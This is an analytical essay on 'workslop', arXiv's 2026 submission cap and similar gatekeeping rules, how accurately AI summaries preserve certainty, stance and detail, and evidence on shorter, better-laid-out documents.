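Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The word comes from BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab, and Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) introduced it in the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*. In a passage that Willison (2025) reprints, they write that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", which describes an externality without using the term.

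The evidence is an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the past month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that each incident took one hour and 56 minutes to resolve, and that workslop made up an estimated 15.4% of all work received. It puts the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

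The $9 million is right only if most employees bear none of the cost. If all 10,000 lost $186 a month, the annual total would be $22.3 million. With 40% affected, it is

$186 × 12 × 10,000 × 0.40 = $8.9 million

The average across the whole workforce is therefore about $74 a month. BetterUp's web page omits the word "affected" and gives $186 as the monthly cost per employee, and press reports repeat this.

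The figures are also hard to reconcile. At $50 an hour, one hour and 56 minutes costs about $97, so a monthly cost of $186 implies about two incidents a month. But if 15.4% of the work people receive is workslop, someone who receives 50 pieces of work a month should get about eight pieces of workslop. People may count only the worst cases as incidents, or they may be unable to estimate these amounts accurately.

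A more serious problem is that most of the two hours may have gone on the task anyway. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, Alex Liebscher, who co-wrote the survey, says that dealing with each instance takes about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. If only those 20 minutes count, the annual cost falls from $8.9 million to about $1.5 million.

Even that leaves out the sender's time. If using AI saved the sender an hour but took up an extra 20 minutes of the recipient's time, the company gained 40 minutes overall. The recipient could still fairly complain, because only the sender saved time.

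All of this depends on what people remembered and guessed. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* notes that the researchers calculated the cost from respondents' own reports of their salaries and time. BetterUp's definition of workslop as content that "masquerades as good work" is also loaded, so a survey about it collects complaints and leaves out AI-written documents that saved the recipient time. Respondents also had to know that AI was involved, which people often can't tell from a text. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees were producing bad memos and slides long before AI.

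BetterUp has a commercial interest in the survey's findings. In its summary of the research, it says that trust and the right attitude to AI prevent workslop, that neither "comes from a better AI tool", and that its platform helps companies develop them. The survey could still be right, and Stanford's involvement adds some credibility, but the $9 million figure is too unreliable to use in a budget.

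Measurements from software logs are more reliable than estimates from memory, but they usually cover only the writer or only the reader. Studies of AI scribes, for instance, often found that the tools saved time for the doctors who wrote the notes, but didn't time the people who read them. A fair test of workslop would have to time both writers and readers, and compare the same task with and without AI.

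The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale* reports a survey in which 40% of workslop came from colleagues at the same level, 18% went from staff to managers, and 16% went from managers to staff. A manager can return a weak report to staff more freely than staff can return one to their manager.

Sending workslop can eventually damage the sender's reputation. About half of recipients thought the sender was less capable and less reliable afterwards, and 42% thought the sender was less trustworthy. Yet 53% of employees admitted to sending it at least some of the time. They may not expect to be found out, or they may care more about saving time now than about their reputation later.

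### Why arXiv limited submissions

An institution that promises to check everything can't ignore careless writers the way a worker can stop opening a careless colleague's reports. arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, relies on about 300 volunteer moderators to make sure papers meet minimum standards, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026).

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) explains why in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, practical limits kept most people from producing independent papers very quickly, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded the usual rate. Now nobody knows what a normal rate is. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

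| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 (first month of the cap) | 42,152 |

Submissions doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. In September there were about 135 papers per moderator. At five minutes a paper, that is 11 hours of unpaid work a month for each. The same papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

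Some of the growth comes from genuine research that AI has sped up, and arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it and the paper meets arXiv's standards. But Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is also seeing more papers with little content, more dense, AI-written papers, and more "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers. As a result, other authors' papers can wait days or weeks for a moderator.

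The cap applies in every subject, although submissions to the artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years while arXiv as a whole doubled. It counts only the person who submits the paper, not the co-authors. A rejected paper still counts toward the cap of two, because a moderator has spent time on it, but a paper withdrawn before arXiv announces it does not. Nobody may also have more than three submissions in progress at once, a limit that 闻乐 (2026) dates to 2024.

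Counting rejected papers toward a submission limit gives authors a reason to screen their own work. Someone with two good papers and a doubtful third has to choose which to submit, and knows better than any moderator which one is doubtful. Van Zandt makes the same argument for a charge, except that here authors use up a submission slot instead of paying money.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September. The total might have been higher without the cap, and one month is very little evidence, so this doesn't prove that the cap failed. But a limit per person doesn't limit the total, since 21,076 people submitting two papers each would reach October's figure.

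Groups can also get round the cap by having different co-authors submit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the announcement that large collaborations would do this. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, points out that paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers for sale, can do the same. Avasthi thinks the cap will instead affect labs that finish three papers after two years of work, or students posting the chapters of a thesis. Avasthi argues that if a small share of authors is causing the problem, arXiv should aim the remedy at them.

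That is a good objection, but moderators lack the time to find those authors. arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It restricted computer science reviews and position papers in October 2025. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, even if they had an academic email address, which had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit AI slop. Submissions still reached a record in September.

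### Journals and conferences under the same pressure

Peer review takes far more time per paper than arXiv's moderation. In October 2026, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) posted on Mastodon that the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, had received 60,000 submissions. He attached a post by another researcher, Denny Zhou, who said this was more than in all the conference's previous years combined. If every paper got three reviews and each review took three hours, reviewers would need 540,000 hours, or about 270 years of full-time work.

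Most of the people who review these papers also write them, so authors as a group do the extra reading themselves. But someone who submits ten papers and reviews five still shifts work onto someone who submits one and reviews five. A conference could ask authors for three reviews per submission, though authors in a hurry might then write the reviews with AI.

The *American Journal of Political Science* has also introduced a submission cap. Its announcement, *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), opens with AI's effect on the work of writing a paper, such as assembling a literature review, cleaning online data and designing an empirical model. These tasks are part of the research itself, so some of the additional papers may be competent. An editor can reject an empty paper after a page or two but needs much longer to reject a competent paper on a minor question.

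Some institutions have stopped accepting submissions. Cutts reports that OSF Preprints, a general preprint server run by the Center for Open Science, paused them indefinitely in August 2025. The pause spares its staff all the work of screening submissions, but it also shuts out researchers with good papers.

### Whom each rule keeps out

In the example of the 20 teams, a cap of one report each would work even better than the charge, because every team would send its important report and gain $100 without paying anything. But this depends on the teams being identical. If one team had three important reports in the same week, the cap would stop two of them, while a $5 charge would let all three through. A cap suits senders who have roughly equal amounts to say, and it is doubtful that scientists do.

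Fees let people with a lot to say keep writing, if they can afford it. A $50 fee is trivial for a well-funded laboratory but a serious obstacle for a student in a poor country. Refunding it when a paper passes moderation would help. If good papers pass 90% of the time and poor ones 10%, a $50 deposit costs $5 on average for a good paper and $45 for a poor one. This makes the fee a costly signal like the one job applications used to provide. But the student still has to find $50 in advance, and the institution now earns money by rejecting papers.

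Screening authors by reputation costs nothing, but newcomers don't have one yet. A doctoral student whose supervisor posts to arXiv every month can easily satisfy its endorsement rule, but someone working alone will find it hard. Hiemstra would go further and have conferences invite speakers instead of choosing among submissions. He thinks this would give more opportunities to women and to researchers from low-income countries. It could if organisers looked for them, but organisers who are short of time tend to invite people they already know.

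Bans come closest to what Avasthi wants, because they fall mainly on people who submit a lot of bad work. Suppose moderators catch one bad paper in ten. Someone who submits a single bad paper has a 10% chance of a ban, and someone who submits 20 has a chance of

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave a similar reason for the one-year bans in a comment that Economist Writing Every Day quotes: they are largely there to stop people from trying again and again. When a rejection has no consequences, a determined author can keep submitting until a tired moderator lets something through.

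But moderators have to read a paper closely enough to justify a ban. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes a critic who doubts that arXiv can do this for so many papers. Bans also tend to catch careless authors, who get a year's suspension for leaving an invented reference in the text. An author with nothing to say still gets through by removing the invented references.

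| Rule | Good senders it keeps out | Poor senders who get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Those with several good documents at once | Groups that take turns to submit |
| Fee | Those with little money, or little to gain personally | Those who profit from being read |
| Endorsement or reputation | Newcomers and outsiders | Well-connected people |
| Ban after an offence | Those who make one honest but serious mistake | Those who hide the signs |
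| Closing to everyone | All of them | None |

Individual readers can also opt out, as Manelius did when he stopped reading AI output that the sender hadn't edited. In Anderson and de Palma's model, a do-not-call list works better than a ban on telemarketing, because people who want the calls can still get them. But too many people join the list, probably because they consider the time they save and ignore what the useful senders lose.

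In the same model, if unwanted messages are only a moderate nuisance, a single gatekeeper who charges for access to readers does better than letting each reader set their own price. This is some support for leaving the decision to an institution such as arXiv, though the model's gatekeeper sells access to advertisers, whereas arXiv doesn't charge for it and exists to share research quickly. A scientist whose third paper of the month has to wait can still post it on a personal website, where far fewer people will find it.

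## Can an AI summary do the skimming?

Readers who can't stop long documents from arriving can ask an AI system to read them instead. Yoskovitz writes that the recipient of a 22-page AI-written report either skims it or pastes it into their own AI for a summary. If the sender started from a few bullet points, one AI has expanded them and another has shrunk them again. Status-Q's *The AI Heat Pump* (2025) asks why the sender doesn't just send the bullet points.

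### From notes to report and back

Suppose an engineer at a water company types four notes and asks an AI system to turn them into a report. Her manager has no time to read it and asks another AI system for a summary.

| Engineer's notes | AI-written report | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced pump 3 on Tuesday | "Engineers replaced pump 3 on Tuesday" | "New pump installed" |
| Leakage down roughly 40% since | "Leakage has fallen by 40%" | "Leakage cut by 40%" |
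| Only measured at night | "Night-time readings informed this analysis" (page 3) | Nothing |
| May need a second valve, about £6,000 | "We recommend a second valve, costing £6,000" | "Next step: second valve (£6,000)" |
| Nothing | "The new pump should also reduce energy use" | "Energy savings expected" |

Both steps keep the new pump and the 40%. The first step drops "roughly" and "may", and the second drops the warning about night-time readings. The energy savings aren't in the notes, and the manager may now approve a £6,000 valve that the engineer only thought they might need.

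This example is invented, but researchers have described similar changes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49%, the edit makes a correct statement false.

A model that expands notes is also more likely to invent details, because the extra words need content. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which models wrote autobiographical entries about 60 days of a real person's life. For each day they had a template, some sample entries and one quotation. The entries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 failed a check against the documented record on all 60 days. A model expanding four notes about a pump has more to work with, but still not enough for 3,000 words.

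The second AI can't restore what the first one lost. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses this limit with a result from information theory:

*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

*X* is the original text, *Z* is a condensed version, and *A* is the answer to some later question. *I* measures how much a text reduces uncertainty about that answer. If *X* is the engineer's notes and *Z* is the manager's summary, the summary can't contain more information about the leak than the notes. An AI system can add general knowledge that may help the manager, such as what a valve does, but its only source of facts about this particular pipe is the notes.

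### Experiments on repeated rewriting

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested a loop much like this one. A model wrote an argument for a given stance on a debate topic, such as raising fuel tax. A second call to the same model, which saw only the topic and the argument, had to say which of five stances the argument expressed. The score is the average chance that a stance comes back unchanged:

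preservation rate = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + *T*₄ + *T*₅) ÷ 5

where *T*₁ to *T*₅ are the chances for the five stances. Guessing would score 0.2. None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with ordinary prompts, averaged over 112 topics.

| Stance at the start | Came back unchanged, GPT-4.1 | Came back unchanged, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 96% | 100% |
| Agree | 60% | 15% |
| Neutral | 80% | 70% |
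| Disagree | 17% | 14% |
| Disagree strongly | 90% | 98% |
| Average | 69% | 59% |

The summaries tended to present moderate views as strong ones. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to check its work and let it reason longer, its average rose to 78%, but this exaggeration was still the most common error.

The score counts a shift from "agree" to "agree strongly" as a failure, just as it counts a complete reversal. That shift is small, and a person asked to argue for a fuel tax might also sound more enthusiastic than they are. Some reversals did occur, though. GPT-5.4 sometimes turned "agree" into "disagree" on the proposition that people should abandon AI.

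In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in single sentences. They asked five models to rewrite findings from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether the new version sounded more or less certain. On average, each model changed the certainty of 30% to 49% of sentences. The figure reached 75% when models rewrote findings as newspaper reports. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. With radiology sentences, one Claude 4.5 model had increased certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

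People also exaggerate scientific findings. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that media coverage exaggerates about 30% of them. The people who helped validate the measure agreed only weakly about which sentences sounded more certain, so some of these shifts in certainty are too subtle for readers to agree on.

Longer chains produce larger distortions. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news story, translated through Thai, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After two rounds the slabs had only damaged the car, and after 100 a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation. Translation through French lost very few facts per round. A memo could plausibly go through two rounds, though not 100.

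When a model rewrites text, the gist usually survives better than the details. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times in a row. Software using the rephrased notes predicted hospital readmissions about as well as before, but it got worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details.

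A fact's position can also affect whether a summary keeps it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a running summary that GPT-6 Luna kept rewriting as new information arrived. A line about someone's favourite skincare brand moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%. When the summary then exceeded its word limit, the system cut off the end, including that line.

### How accurate are AI summaries?

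Summarizing a text just once can also exaggerate its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described whole categories of people or things instead of those studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract said that a procedure for patients with a threatened limb "was safe and could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek's summary called the procedure a "safe and effective treatment option".

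The table shows how often newer models drew broad conclusions when summarising 100 medical abstracts.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

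Asking for accuracy backfired with every model here that was tested with and without that request, except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee found no reliable difference between Claude's summaries and the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, so a larger test might have found a difference.

They also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

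The test is strict enough to count it against a summary if "did not" becomes "does not" in a finding that coffee did not cause more irregular heartbeats. Many readers would accept that change, but a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know which patients were in the trial.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on a harder task that required finding sources as well as condensing them. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave to news questions in May and June 2025. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

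Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants had one in 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%. The broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences, so they have a reason to judge harshly. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the test, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

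Newer models write polished summaries, but careful human writers still do better on content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who didn't know which was which ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points for how informative and faithful they were, while GPT-5.4 and Claude led the human summaries by 0.13 to 0.25 points for coherence. These score gaps are fairly small, and a busy manager rarely has a careful human summary to use instead.

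Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found larger errors in even newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. He asked them whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions, which came from newly accepted papers and so were probably new. The answers contained 43 claims that an earlier paper had answered a question or come very close, and 34 of those claims were wrong. Describing how a paper bears on a new question is harder than summarising it, but readers often want this from a summary.

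Chatbots did better in a test of propaganda reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

These tests measure different things, so they don't show a single trend. Newer systems write more smoothly and answer some news questions better, but they still tend to overstate what a source says.

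### Inventions, omissions and emphasis

An invented fact is easier to catch than an omission because it appears in the summary. The manager who reads "energy savings expected" can search the report for evidence or ask the engineer, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to ask whether anyone had measured the leak during the day.

Condensing a text tends to remove this kind of detail. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), specific numbers, unusual cases and exceptions to general rules disappear first. A summary may include the fact that a cancer drug works against several related proteins but leave out the figures for how well it works against each. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) describes AI-written science articles that covered the right topic but left out a key relationship, so readers couldn't answer a question about it.

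Software isn't yet good at spotting omissions. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with one version in each pair leaving out a fact that the other included. They scored each tool by the chance that it would rate the incomplete version as more likely to have an omission. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best existing tool they tried scored 0.64.

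The researchers' own method changes the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. This scored 0.76 to 0.83, but only about 0.6 after they corrected for the effect of merely rewording the source. They used fairly small models, and larger ones would probably do better. Somebody still has to specify which fact to look for, and a person who hasn't read the source may not know.

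Misplaced emphasis is harder to identify, because every sentence may be defensible. When Zyskind asked GPT-6 Astra for a yes-or-no judgement, it correctly classed 98% of the 40 research questions as unstudied. Only 8% of its ordinary answers contained a plain statement to that effect. Most of the others described the question as open but presented earlier work as having covered most of it. A researcher who read one of those answers might drop a good project even though the answer contained no false statement about whether the project was new.

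### What readers learn from summaries

An accurate summary may still teach people less than finding the information themselves. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. People who learned about a topic from an AI synthesis tended to develop shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to web searchers having to find and combine the information themselves.

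Participants then wrote advice based on what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. infoDOCKET's *AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) reports that they found advice based on AI searches less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and were less willing to follow it.

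PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants received the same pay however good their advice was, so people with a personal stake might behave differently. The study also compared people who read AI summaries with people who searched the web, but an employee who asks for a summary of a 22-page report may otherwise have read none of it, and shallow knowledge is better than none.

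AI rewriting can improve understanding when it keeps the content. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts or AI-simplified versions, on subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Readers of the simplified versions answered 3.9 percentage points more questions correctly, and the gain remained when people couldn't look back at the text. The researchers designed their system to lose as little content as possible, so the result supports plainer wording but doesn't show that shortening a text helps.

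Interactive summaries may help too. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read fixed summaries written by humans and used AI summaries that they could discuss with a chatbot. Comprehension was better with the AI summaries, even though they were shorter (285 words versus 398). People who sent more messages didn't gain more, so it isn't clear how much the conversation contributed.

### Is a summary better than a quick skim?

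An AI summary has some advantages over skimming. It can answer the reader's own question, such as whether a 90-page lease allows pets, and draw on every page. Skimmers mostly remember main ideas and easily miss a detail on a late page. AI can also summarise documents that nobody would otherwise open, such as 3,000 responses to a public consultation.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people learn more from a few minutes with an AI summary or from the same time with the original document. *TreeReader* (2025) comes closest. Participants had five minutes to skim a review paper, either as an ordinary PDF or in a tool that arranges AI summaries in a tree. They rated their understanding of the paper higher with the tool, but the study didn't test what they had understood. A fluent summary could easily increase readers' confidence more than their understanding.

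In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure, using either the full record alone or the full record with an AI summary. They took 9.5 minutes on average with the summary and 10.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians could open the record whenever they doubted the summary, and this checking may have taken up some of the time the summary saved.

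Simple arithmetic shows what such an experiment would need to measure. Suppose each correct point a reader takes in is worth *v*, and each false one costs *L*. A summary beats a skim of the same length when

*pav* − *p*(1 − *a*)*L* > *sv*

where *p* is the share of important points in the summary, *a* is the share of those that it states correctly, and *s* is the share that a skimmer would pick up. If the summary includes 70% of the points and gets 90% of those right, while a skimmer would pick up 35%, this becomes

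0.63*v* − 0.07*L* > 0.35*v*

so the summary is better as long as *L* is less than four times *v*. A false point in an industry newsletter probably costs less than that, and a wrong drug dose costs far more. The percentages are made up, and the formula assumes that skimmers never misremember anything, which favours skimming. It also treats a missing point as worth nothing, when missing an allergy could be the most expensive mistake of all.

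### When to rely on one

Whether a summary is safe to use depends on what an error would cost and how easily the reader can check the source.

| | Source is easy to check | Source is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **An error costs little** | Rely on the summary, as with a newsletter | Rely on it for a rough idea, as with a long online discussion in a foreign language |
| **An error costs a lot** | Use it to find the passages to read, as with a contract | Read the original or ask someone who has, as with a patient's scattered paper records |

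Links to the exact passage make checking much quicker. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* describes software that extracts facts from medical records and shows where each one came from. Four clinicians each processed ten patients' records by hand and ten by correcting the software's output. Correcting the output took less time and was more accurate.

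Links in an AI summary help only readers who click them, and few do. Yoskovitz cites a Pew study of 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults, in which people clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. They clicked through to a website in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. Some may have found what they needed without clicking, since summaries might appear more often for easy questions. But many people seem to trust summaries more than the tests justify. The EBU reports that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

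Readers can also ask an AI system, as a separate task, to check each claim in a summary against the source. In Zyskind's tests on altered research questions, models that did this rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims about earlier papers and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. This check takes the reader little time, but it only covers claims that appear in the summary. To catch an omission, the reader has to know what could be missing and look for it in the source. For example, a nurse who needs to know about a patient's allergies should search the record for them even if the summary doesn't mention any.

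## What makes a document cheaper to read without losing content?

A writer who shortens a document before sending it saves every reader the trouble of summarising it. The writer also usually knows which points matter, while an AI summariser has to infer them. Researchers have tested shorter and better-organised versions of emails, web pages and consent forms on readers. These versions usually helped, but many changed the content as well as the length.

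### Shorter emails

Rogers and Lasky-Fink (2020), in *Write shorter messages*, describe a randomised trial in which they asked 7,002 American school board members by email to fill in a survey. Half received a 127-word email, and half received a 49-word version with five sentences cut from the middle. Both ended with the survey link. Of those who received the short email, 4.8% (about 168 people) clicked the link, compared with 2.7% (about 95) of those who received the long one. When Rogers and Lasky-Fink asked 148 people to predict the result, 67% expected the longer email to do better.

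Some recipients probably saw a block of text and left it for later, and others may have given up before they reached the link, as skimmers do when they stop learning enough. The length also made the survey look like more work. Behavioral Scientist's *When Writing for Busy Readers, Less Is More*, an extract from Rogers and Lasky-Fink's book, describes a separate study of the same two emails, in which 29% of people who saw the short email thought the survey would take less than five minutes, compared with 15% of people who saw the long one.

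The trial can't separate these explanations, because cutting the middle of the email also moved the link closer to the top. A long email with the link in its first line might have done almost as well. Much of the long email also told board members how important and busy they were, which they didn't need to know to click the link. In The Campaign Workshop's *7 Questions with Todd Rogers about Voter Communication*, Rogers says he has never found the longer version of a message to work better. But the messages he mentions are simple requests, such as to fill in a survey, and don't have to explain anything difficult.

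Before opening a document, people also guess how long it will take to read, and sometimes they guess too high. *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019) reports trials for the UK government. In one trial with 1,832 people, adding a "5 min read" label and a sentence giving the same estimate raised the share who opened a shop's privacy policy from 16% to 33%. A label with a much longer time, such as three hours, might well have discouraged them.

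### The same words in a better layout

Rogers and Lasky-Fink also report a trial that didn't cut any words. In the trial, 22,694 parents received two sentences by text, the first thanking them and the second asking them to fill in a survey. Half received both sentences in one message, and half received them in separate messages. Separating the sentences increased responses by 15%. The request then came at the beginning of a message, where a skimmer is most likely to look, although two notifications may also have attracted more attention than one.

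Jakob Nielsen and John Morkes compared five versions of a website about Nebraska. *How Users Read on the Web* (Nielsen, 1997) gives the other versions' gains over one written like an advertisement, using a score that combined measures such as how quickly people finished tasks, how many mistakes they made and what they remembered.

| Version | What changed | Gain in usability score |
|---|---|---|
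| Concise | About half the words | 58% |
| Scannable | Same words, with the attractions in a bulleted list | 47% |
| Objective | Same facts, without the boasting | 27% |
| Combined | All three changes | 124% |

The scannable version is the best evidence that layout matters, because it kept every word. A list lets a skimmer find the start of each item without reading the sentence around it. The concise version cut content as well as padding. Its sample paragraph left out how many people visited each attraction, which would have made it worse for anyone who wanted those figures. Nielsen's article doesn't report how many people took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

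Nielsen was surprised that removing the boasting helped people perform better. He suggests that someone who reads that Nebraska is full of "internationally recognized attractions" stops to disagree, which takes time away from the facts.

### Headings and conclusions

Skimmers jump to headings, so they can easily miss something that has none. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, gave 749 internet users one of 15 versions of real companies' privacy policies and asked them questions about it. One policy of 13 printed pages had its only link for opting out of marketing emails halfway through, in the middle of a paragraph without a heading. Only 33% of its readers correctly said the link existed, no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

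Readers tend to notice information at the end of a document. Two of the reports in the study used a standard format and described identical practices, but one had an extra opt-out link at the very end. 79% answered correctly with that report, compared with 51% with the other. This fits the "begin and end" path in Loizides's triage study.

Structured abstracts apply the same idea to scientific papers by dividing the summary at the top under headings such as "Methods" and "Results". Hartley reviewed the research in *Current findings from research on structured abstracts* and concluded that they are better than ordinary abstracts. But they tend to be longer and contain more information, since a heading reminds the author to put something under it. In many of the experiments, the researchers wrote the structured versions themselves, so they may have been comparing good writing with ordinary writing.

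Hartley and Betts (2007), in *Effects of Spacing and Titles on Judgements of the Effectiveness of Structured Abstracts*, found that both the layout and the subheadings made readers rate abstracts more highly, but ratings don't show whether people learned more. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats for clinical guideline development groups* provides some evidence on speed, from a trial of tables that gather a medical review's main results in one place. Readers with such a table took 1.5 minutes to find the risk in the untreated group, compared with 4 minutes without it. The times didn't differ reliably for the other three things they had to find.

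The argument for putting the conclusion first depends mostly on where people look. According to *The SQUIRE guidelines for quality improvement reporting*, readers often start with the conclusions of an abstract and read the rest only if they are interested. If half of a report's readers stop after the first page, a recommendation on page nine reaches at most half of them. But Duggan and Payne found with half-paragraphs that openings aren't automatically more useful, so the writer has to put something important there.

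### How much can a writer cut?

Consent forms for medical research are a good way to test whether text can be cut without losing content, because researchers can check what people understood. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 334 American adults one of three forms about the same stroke-prevention trial. Participants then had to answer 14 questions without looking back at the form.

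| Form | Words | Minutes to read at 250 words a minute | Questions answered correctly | Readers who found it too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,080 | 28 | 65.7% | 40% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 16 | 79.3% | 12% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.5 | 69.3% | 16% |

People learned most from the medium form. Emanuel and colleagues had also simplified its language and added tables and a timeline of clinic visits, so its advantage over the original didn't come from length alone. The medium and short forms were almost equally easy to read, so the drop in learning from the medium form to the short one is better evidence that the last round of cuts removed too much.

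The short form still looks worthwhile, because its readers did a fifth of the reading and knew about as much as readers of the original. Saving that much reading would be excellent for a newsletter, but it matters less for someone deciding whether to take an experimental drug, who can reasonably spend another ten minutes.

Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms in the START trial*, studied 4,229 people joining an HIV trial. Some clinics used a 5,927-word consent form and others a 1,821-word one. The short form saved about 16 minutes of reading, and overall comprehension didn't differ reliably between the two. With the short form, 80% understood that chance would decide when they started treatment, compared with 82% with the long one. However, staff also explained the study in person, usually for an hour or more at nearly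 half of the clinics, and this could have made up for anything the short form left out.

Simpler wording may matter as much as shorter text. Rogers and Lasky-Fink describe a trial of school truancy letters involving 130,000 Californian students. The new letters were shorter, easier to read and less threatening, and were an estimated 40% more effective at reducing absences over the next month. Parents may have responded to any of those changes.

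### Can software remove the padding?

An AI system could try to shorten text automatically. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truncation*, point out that any such method has a very simple competitor, which is to stop early. If software reduces a 400-word answer to 300 words, its version should contain more of the original content than the first 300 words did. In general, it should satisfy

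*C*(shortened answer) > *C*(first *n* words of the original)

where *C* is the amount of content kept and *n* is the length of the shortened answer. Otherwise the software has only found a complicated way of cutting off the end.

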